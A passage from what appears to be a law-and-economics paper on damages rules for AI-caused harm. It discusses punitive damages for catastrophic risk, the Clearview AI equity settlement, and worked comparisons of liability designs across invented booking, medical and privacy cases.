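Suppose a developer worth $50 billion takes a one-in-a-million risk of a $10 trillion catastrophe. The expected harm is $10 million, so a $1 million precaution that removed the risk would be well worth buying. But the developer can lose at most $50 billion, so its expected loss is only $50,000, and it skips the precaution. Now suppose skipping the precaution also creates a 1% chance of a smaller incident that does $50 million of harm. If a court would then award $1 billion in punitive damages on top of $50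 million in compensation, the punitive damages alone would add $10 million to the developer's expected loss, and it would buy the precaution.

The general formula divides the expected uninsurable harm, *R*, by the expected number of lesser incidents, *n*:

punitive damages per incident = *R* / *n*

This matters for software that repeats its errors. If the developer's carelessness would probably cause 10,000 small incidents, rather than creating a 1% chance of one, the right addition is $1,000 per incident. An award of $1 billion for each would be 1 million times too high.

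Nobody has good data on catastrophes that have never happened, and both sides would stand to gain or lose a lot of money depending on the estimate. If one expert put the chance of the catastrophe at one in a million and another put it at one in 10,000, the punitive damages would be $1 billion by the first estimate and $100 billion by the second, which would bankrupt the developer. The proposal also depends on warning incidents, and Weil accepts that it would not work well if they were rare or if developers expected them to be. Even after a warning incident, the catastrophe might happen before the courts had finished with the first case.

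Developers might also learn to prevent the small incidents without reducing the large risk. For example, a company could train its model to avoid embarrassing errors that attract lawsuits while leaving a more dangerous capability unchanged. Weil would therefore award the extra damages only to the extent that the best way to prevent the smaller harm would also have reduced the catastrophic risk. This condition is sensible, but it gives the court another difficult question to answer.

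American law would be an obstacle too. The $1 billion is 20 times the compensation, well above the ratios the Supreme Court suggested in *State Farm*. Insurers in some states could not cover it, and policies with the new ISO exclusion would not cover it either. A legislature could avoid some of these problems by setting a fixed sum for particular kinds of near miss, such as a model giving a user working instructions for a biological weapon. The sum would be crude, but developers could know it in advance and insurers could price it.

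### Clearview AI and payment in shares

A company that has already caused harm and has neither money nor insurance can still offer part of its future earnings. Clearview AI collects photographs from public websites and uses AI to match faces, so that customers can identify a stranger from a picture. People across the United States sued the company after The New York Times described its business in 2020. A mediator later concluded that Clearview could not pay a judgment of even tens of millions of dollars. If only 1 million people in Illinois had been entitled to $1,000 each under the state's biometric privacy law, the company would have owed $1 billion.

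Clearview and the class settled for a stake in the company. If Clearview went public or someone bought it, the class would receive the value of a 23% share. Alternatively, a court-appointed settlement master could sell the stake or, until September 30, 2027, demand 17% of the company's revenue since the settlement's final approval. With Clearview valued at about $225 million in January 2024, the stake was worth about $52 million. Schaack (2025), in *Injury Equity*, calls such deals "future stakes settlements" and presents them as a way to recover money from companies that cannot pay a judgment.

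Many of the people the deal was meant to compensate disliked it. All eight original class representatives refused to agree to it, and the lead lawyers replaced them. According to Biometric Update, several class members told the judge that they did not want to profit from Clearview's success and would rather see it bankrupt. Public Citizen, which represented two objectors, argued that the deal in effect made people endorse the conduct they were suing over, and might pay them nothing. A group of states objected that Clearview could keep using people's faces. Bloomberg Law's *Clearview AI Biometric Deal Faces Renewed Pushback From States* (2025) reports that the states wanted at least a way for everyone in the country to opt out.

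A federal judge approved the settlement in March 2025, but the Seventh Circuit threw out the approval on July 13, 2026. Judge Hamilton's opinion in *In re Clearview AI* (2026) based the decision on how the class would divide the money. Each person from Illinois would get ten shares, each person from California, New York or Virginia five, and everyone else one. Nobody in the negotiations represented only the people who would get one share, though the differences may have been fair, since Illinois has the strongest law.

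The court found nothing inherently wrong with payment in equity. Bankruptcy might have left the class with a few cents on the dollar or nothing, and if Clearview prospered, its victims would receive more. But Hamilton faulted the trial judge for approving the deal without examining the company's revenue, which determined what the cash alternative was worth. The opinion also mentions Schaack's idea of letting class members sell their shares to one another, so that those who object to owning part of Clearview could take cash.

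Equity raises the amount a young company can pay. Suppose a start-up with $8 million in cash and a $100 million valuation from investors had run the faulty booking agent. A 30% stake would give its customers about $30 million, half of what they lost, without closing the business.

The objectors correctly noticed a weakness in using a stake as a deterrent. Past conduct fixes the stake's size, so Clearview would owe no larger share for adding another million faces to its database. If those faces made the company $10 million more valuable, the class would gain $2.3 million and the other owners would keep $7.7 million. A settlement in shares can pay for past harm, but giving the company a reason to stop also requires an injunction or a charge for each further violation. An earlier settlement with the American Civil Liberties Union had barred Clearview from giving private parties access to its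 database unless it complied with the Illinois law. The class settlement added no such limit, so the company's government business could continue as before.

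## Running the same harm through each design

A rule that works for millions of small losses can fail for a few hundred large ones, so this section tries each design on three invented cases with different kinds of harm. In each case, the firm has $500 million in assets and an even chance of having to pay.

In the booking example, an agent's wrongful cancellations cost 2 million customers $30 each, or $60 million in total. In the injury case, an error in a medical AI model gravely injures 200 people at a cost of $5 million each, or $1 billion in total. In the privacy case, an AI assistant sends the private messages of 2 million customers to an advertising company, three times per customer, and nobody can prove a loss.

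### Six designs and five questions

In individual suits, courts award only proven losses, and only 2,000 of the travel customers sue. In the class action with fixed sums, the award is $1,000 per violation, or the actual loss if that is greater. A judge's cut then leaves between 2% and 10% of the total. The 2% comes from *Golan*, where Jones Day (2019) puts the cut at 98%, and the 10% comes from the latest ruling in *Montera*. The fixed cap is $40 million, or 4% of the travel firm's yearly turnover. Another design sets damages at the harm divided by the chance that the firm will have to pay. Under compulsory insurance, an insurer pays proven losses, and an industry pool backs the insurer.

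The table shows, for each design, whether the expected payment matches the harm, whether the next repetition still costs something, whether the payer can pay, whether the firm could have predicted the sum, and whether a court would be likely to order it. The first two determine how much care a firm takes and whether it stops. The third matters because victims need the payer to have the money. The last two matter because a firm can't plan for a sum it can't predict, and may ignore one that no court will order.

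| Case | Design | Owed if the firm loses | Expected payment against harm | Does the next act cost anything? | Can the payer pay? | Predictable? | Would a court order it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bookings | Individual suits | 2,000 × $30 = $60,000 | $30,000, far too low | Almost nothing | Yes | Roughly | Yes |
| Bookings | Fixed sums | 6 million × $1,000 = $6 billion | $250 million, too high | Not after 500,000 acts | No | Only the maximum | Unlikely |
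| Bookings | Judge's cut | 2% to 10% of $6 billion = $120 million to $600 million | $60 million to $250 million, right or too high | Only if the judge cuts the rate per act | Not at the top | No | Yes |
| Bookings | Fixed cap | $40 million | $20 million, too low | Not after 40,000 acts | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Bookings | Harm ÷ chance | $60 million ÷ 0.5 = $120 million | $60 million, a match | Yes, $20 | Yes | Roughly | If a statute allows it |
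| Bookings | Insurance and pool | $60 million | $30 million, half | Only through the premium | Yes | Yes, the premium | Yes |
| Injuries | Individual suits | 200 × $5 million = $1 billion | $250 million, a quarter | Not after 100 injuries | Half | Roughly | Yes |
| Injuries | Fixed sums | $1 billion, since actual losses are greater | $250 million, a quarter | Not after 100 injuries | Half | Roughly | Perhaps not as a class |
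| Injuries | Judge's cut | $1 billion, since the losses are proven | $250 million, a quarter | Not after 100 injuries | Half | Roughly | Perhaps not as a class |
| Injuries | Fixed cap | $40 million | $20 million, 2% | Not after 8 injuries | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Injuries | Harm ÷ chance | $1 billion ÷ 0.5 = $2 billion | $250 million, a quarter | Not after 50 injuries | A quarter | Roughly | Perhaps |
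| Injuries | Insurance and pool | $1 billion | $500 million, half | Only through the premium | Yes | Yes, the premium | Yes |
| Privacy | Individual suits | Nothing | Nothing | No | Nothing to pay | Yes | Nothing to order |
| Privacy | Fixed sums | 6 million × $1,000 = $6 billion | $250 million, harm unknown | Not after 500,000 acts | No | Only the maximum | Unlikely |
| Privacy | Judge's cut | $120 million to $600 million | $60 million to $250 million, harm unknown | Only if the judge cuts the rate per act | Not at the top | No | Probably |
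| Privacy | Fixed cap | $40 million | $20 million, harm unknown | Not after 40,000 acts | Yes | Yes | Probably |
| Privacy | Harm ÷ chance | $12 million if each act does $1 of harm, $1.2 billion if $100 | $6 million to $250 million | Yes, until the money runs out | Depends on the value | No | Only with evidence of harm |
| Privacy | Insurance and pool | Nothing | Nothing | No | Nothing to pay | Yes | Nothing to order |

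For the bookings, a judge can cut the damages to the right total of $120 million, but the firm could not have known beforehand that the judge would. In March 2025, Judge Richard Seeborg of the Northern District of California reconsidered the damages in *Montera v. Premier Nutrition Corporation*, a case about the deceptively marketed drink Joint Juice. The buyers now wanted $500 per sale, or $83 million, and he again awarded $50 per sale, or $8.3 million. He found almost no guidance from appeals courts on how far to cut, and even the buyers' lawyers acknowledged that there was no reason why any particular figure below $83 million would be improper. He chose $50 because a second New York statute sets that amount, and the travel firm may have no second statute to point to.

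Courts have come closer to a total based on harm when a statute leaves the amount open. In *United States v. DISH Network L.L.C.*, Easterbrook (2020) calculated that a satellite TV company's 66 million telemarketing violations could cost up to $660 billion at $10,000 each, which he called "impossible to justify". The trial judge had awarded $280 million, or about $4 per violation, by taking 20% of a year's profits. Easterbrook saw no constitutional problem with $4 but sent the award back because of that method. According to the Department of Justice, DISH eventually paid $210 million, or about $3.20 per violation. If an unwanted call does $1 of harm, $3.20 is the right penalty when callers have to pay for about 31% of such calls.

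In the injury case, the amount per victim hardly matters. The firm's money runs out after 100 injuries at $5 million each, or after 50 at $10 million each, but the firm expects to lose $250 million either way. A class action also adds little, since someone who has lost $5 million can find a lawyer without one.

### The chance of being caught, and carrying on regardless

The next table varies the travel firm's chance of having to pay for its $60 million of harm. In the last column, that chance is one in two, and the firm discovers the fault on day 15 but leaves the agent running for the remaining 15 days. The agent's 3 million cancellations in those 15 days cause $30 million of harm.

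| Design | Expected payment at 10% | At 50% | At 90% | Expected extra cost of carrying on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individual suits | $6,000 | $30,000 | $54,000 | $15,000 |
| Fixed sums | $50 million | $250 million | $450 million | Nothing |
| Judge's cut to 2% | $12 million | $60 million | $108 million | $30 million, if the rate is $20 per act |
| Fixed cap | $4 million | $20 million | $36 million | Nothing |
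| Harm ÷ chance | $50 million | $60 million | $60 million | $30 million |
| Insurance and pool | $6 million | $30 million | $54 million | $15 million, which the insurer pays |

If the firm has a 10% chance of being caught, $1,000 per cancellation works as well as the formula, but only because either one takes everything the firm owns. At 90%, the $1,000 award costs the firm seven and a half times the harm. A 2% cut is right only at 50%, and a judge who always cut by the same percentage would undercharge the firms that hide their faults best. With the $40 million cap and a 10% chance, the firm would not even make the $5 million fix.

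Fixed sums would not stop the firm even if the rate tripled for wilful violations, as Klotz notes it can under the Telephone Consumer Protection Act. Tripling the rate after day 15 would raise the total from $6 billion to $12 billion, but the firm has only $500 million and could pay neither.

When ViSalus asked to pay $1 per call instead of $500, Judge Michael Simon objected that this would make a constitutional penalty for one violation unconstitutional if a company committed the violation often enough, according to SupplySide Supplement Journal's *Ninth Circuit likely to decide $925 million damages verdict against ViSalus*. His objection is a good one against setting the rate by working backwards from a tolerable total, but it is weaker against basing the rate on the harm from each call.

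If the medical firm discovers its error after 100 injuries, it already stands to lose everything it owns. The other 100 victims add nothing to its own losses under any of these designs, unless its insurer raises the premium.

### A combined rule, step by step

A single statute could combine the parts that work. The rule below is an illustration, not an established proposal, and uses round numbers to keep the arithmetic simple.

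This design starts by counting people. Each person has one claim for everything that one fault did to them, so nobody has to decide how many steps of a program make a violation. Counting people instead of violations can lower the total as much as a judge's reduction of the award. The Joint Juice buyers wanted $83 million, or $1,765 per household, which implies about 47,000 households. At $500 per household instead of per sale, the total would have been about $23.5 million. The law firm Reed Smith notes that federal courts have no clear standard for choosing between people and violations under the New York statutes.

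Each person receives their loss divided by the firm's chance, before anyone discovered the fault, of having to pay. A customer who lost three bookings gets $30 ÷ 0.5 = $60, and one who lost a single booking gets $20, so the firm pays more for harming the same person repeatedly, even though this design counts people. Where a loss has no price, the legislature sets a value per person. In the privacy case that value is $25, so each person gets $50 after the same division.

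After notice, every further act counts separately and costs the firm twice the usual amount. A firm has notice when a regulator or court has described the fault, or when there is proof that the firm had found it itself. If the firm can't switch the system off, it gets a short time to repair it. The formula alone would not justify doubling the rate, but the firm is now choosing to harm people, and the law should make it stop even if the court has underestimated the loss. Firms should not be able to avoid notice by handing the system to a contractor. In *DISH*, Easterbrook treated what the company's retailers knew as the company's own knowledge, although its contracts said they were not its agents.

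Finally, if the firm can't pay everything it owes, the rule puts its money toward the victims' losses first. Compulsory insurance pays up to $300 million of any losses still unpaid, and a pool of firms with similar systems pays the rest. Neither covers damages above the victims' losses, because insurers often exclude multiplied damages and a pool would make careful firms pay a careless one's penalty.

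| | Bookings | Injuries | Privacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amount per person | $30 ÷ 0.5 = $60 | $5 million ÷ 0.5 = $10 million | $25 ÷ 0.5 = $50 |
| Total owed | 2 million × $60 = $120 million | 200 × $10 million = $2 billion | 2 million × $50 = $100 million |
| Does the firm's expected payment match the harm? | Yes, $60 million | No, $250 million against $1 billion | $50 million, harm unknown |
| Does the next act cost the firm anything? | $20, or $40 after notice | Nothing after 50 injuries | Nothing for the same person before notice, $100 after |
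| Can the victims' losses be paid? | Yes | Yes: $500 million from the firm, $300 million from the insurer, $200 million from the pool | Yes |
| Could the firm predict the sum? | Roughly | Roughly | Yes, once it knows how many people it affected |
| Would a court order it? | Probably | Probably for the losses, less surely for the rest | Uncertain in federal court |
| Total if notice comes halfway and the firm carries on | $60 million + 3 million × $40 = $180 million | $1 billion + 100 × $20 million = $3 billion | $100 million + 3 million × $100 = $400 million |

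(The last privacy figure assumes that every customer had suffered at least one disclosure before notice.)

The rule works well in the booking example. After notice, the firm owes $8 million for each further day, so the $5 million fix pays for itself in 15 hours, or in 30 if the firm still has an even chance of escaping liability. Even if the firm ignores the notice, it can afford the $180 million.

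In the injury case, the victims recover their losses if they win, but the firm still takes too little care. Suppose the model has a one-in-1,000 chance each year of causing the 200 injuries, and testing would cut that to one in 10,000. The tests would prevent an expected $900,000 of harm a year. They would reduce the firm's own expected losses by $225,000 and, if its insurer noticed the improvement, its premiums by $135,000. If the tests cost $500,000, the firm won't buy them to save $360,000, even though they would prevent more harm than they cost. Its savings would reach $900,000 only if insurance covered the full $1.5 billion that the firm can't pay, and few insurers would sell that much coverage.

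Doubling the rate after notice doesn't make the medical firm stop either, since it has nothing left to lose. But once 100 people are injured and their losses equal the firm's assets, each further injury costs its insurer an expected $2.5 million, until the insurer's $300 million runs out. The statute should therefore let the insurer demand that the firm switch the model off, and let a regulator order the shutdown.

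### When nobody can measure the harm

The combined rule's answer to the privacy case depends on the assumed harm of $25 per person. If the disclosures did $2.50 of harm to each person, the total harm was $5 million and the firm expects to pay ten times too much. If they did $250, the total was $500 million and the firm expects to pay a tenth of the right amount. The rule counts people and divides by the chance that the firm will have to pay, but neither step corrects an error in the harm per person.

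Judges without such a figure face an even wider range. In New Mexico's privacy case, Meta argued that nobody had proved any harm. Its lowest proposal was $345 million, less than a hundredth of the most the state asked for, according to Law360's *Judge Should Penalize Meta $40B In Latest Trial, NM Argues*. Law360's *Takeaways From Meta's $25B Data Privacy Trial Loss* reports that the resulting $25 billion judgment is believed to be the largest commercial verdict in American history in nominal dollars. A legislature's guess of $25 could be badly wrong, but the firm would know it in advance and legislators could revise it as evidence improved.

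A statutory value may not be enough to get the claims into federal court. In January 2026 the Ninth Circuit held that every member of a class seeking money must show standing, meaning a concrete injury that entitles them to sue, before the case reaches trial (U.S. Chamber of Commerce, *Healy v. Milliman, Inc.*). One dispute in that case was whether mismatched Social Security numbers adequately proved each member's injury (Skadden, *The Class Action Chronicle*, 2026). A concrete injury need not cost money, though. The Eighth Circuit found two unwanted answering machine messages sufficient (Justia, *Golan v. FreeEats.com, Inc.*, 2019). Customers whose private messages reached an advertiser probably have a better claim to standing than the people who received those messages, but people whose data the assistant merely stored in the wrong place might not.

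The firm's gain is easier to measure than the harm. If the advertising company paid 50 cents per disclosure, the firm earned $3 million, and a total liability of $6 million would cancel its expected profit. In a separate paper on harm and gain, Polinsky and Shavell find that harm is generally the better basis, because a court that slightly underestimates the gain leaves the wrongdoing profitable. The gain is still useful for checking whether the legislature's value is high enough to deter deliberate disclosures. At $25 per person, the firm expects to pay $50 million for a $3 million profit, so it would not sell the messages, and the exact value hardly matters. The value matters much more if the assistant is useful and discloses messages by accident. The firm would then skip worthwhile safeguards if the value were too low, and could withdraw a product that does more good than harm if it were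 too high.
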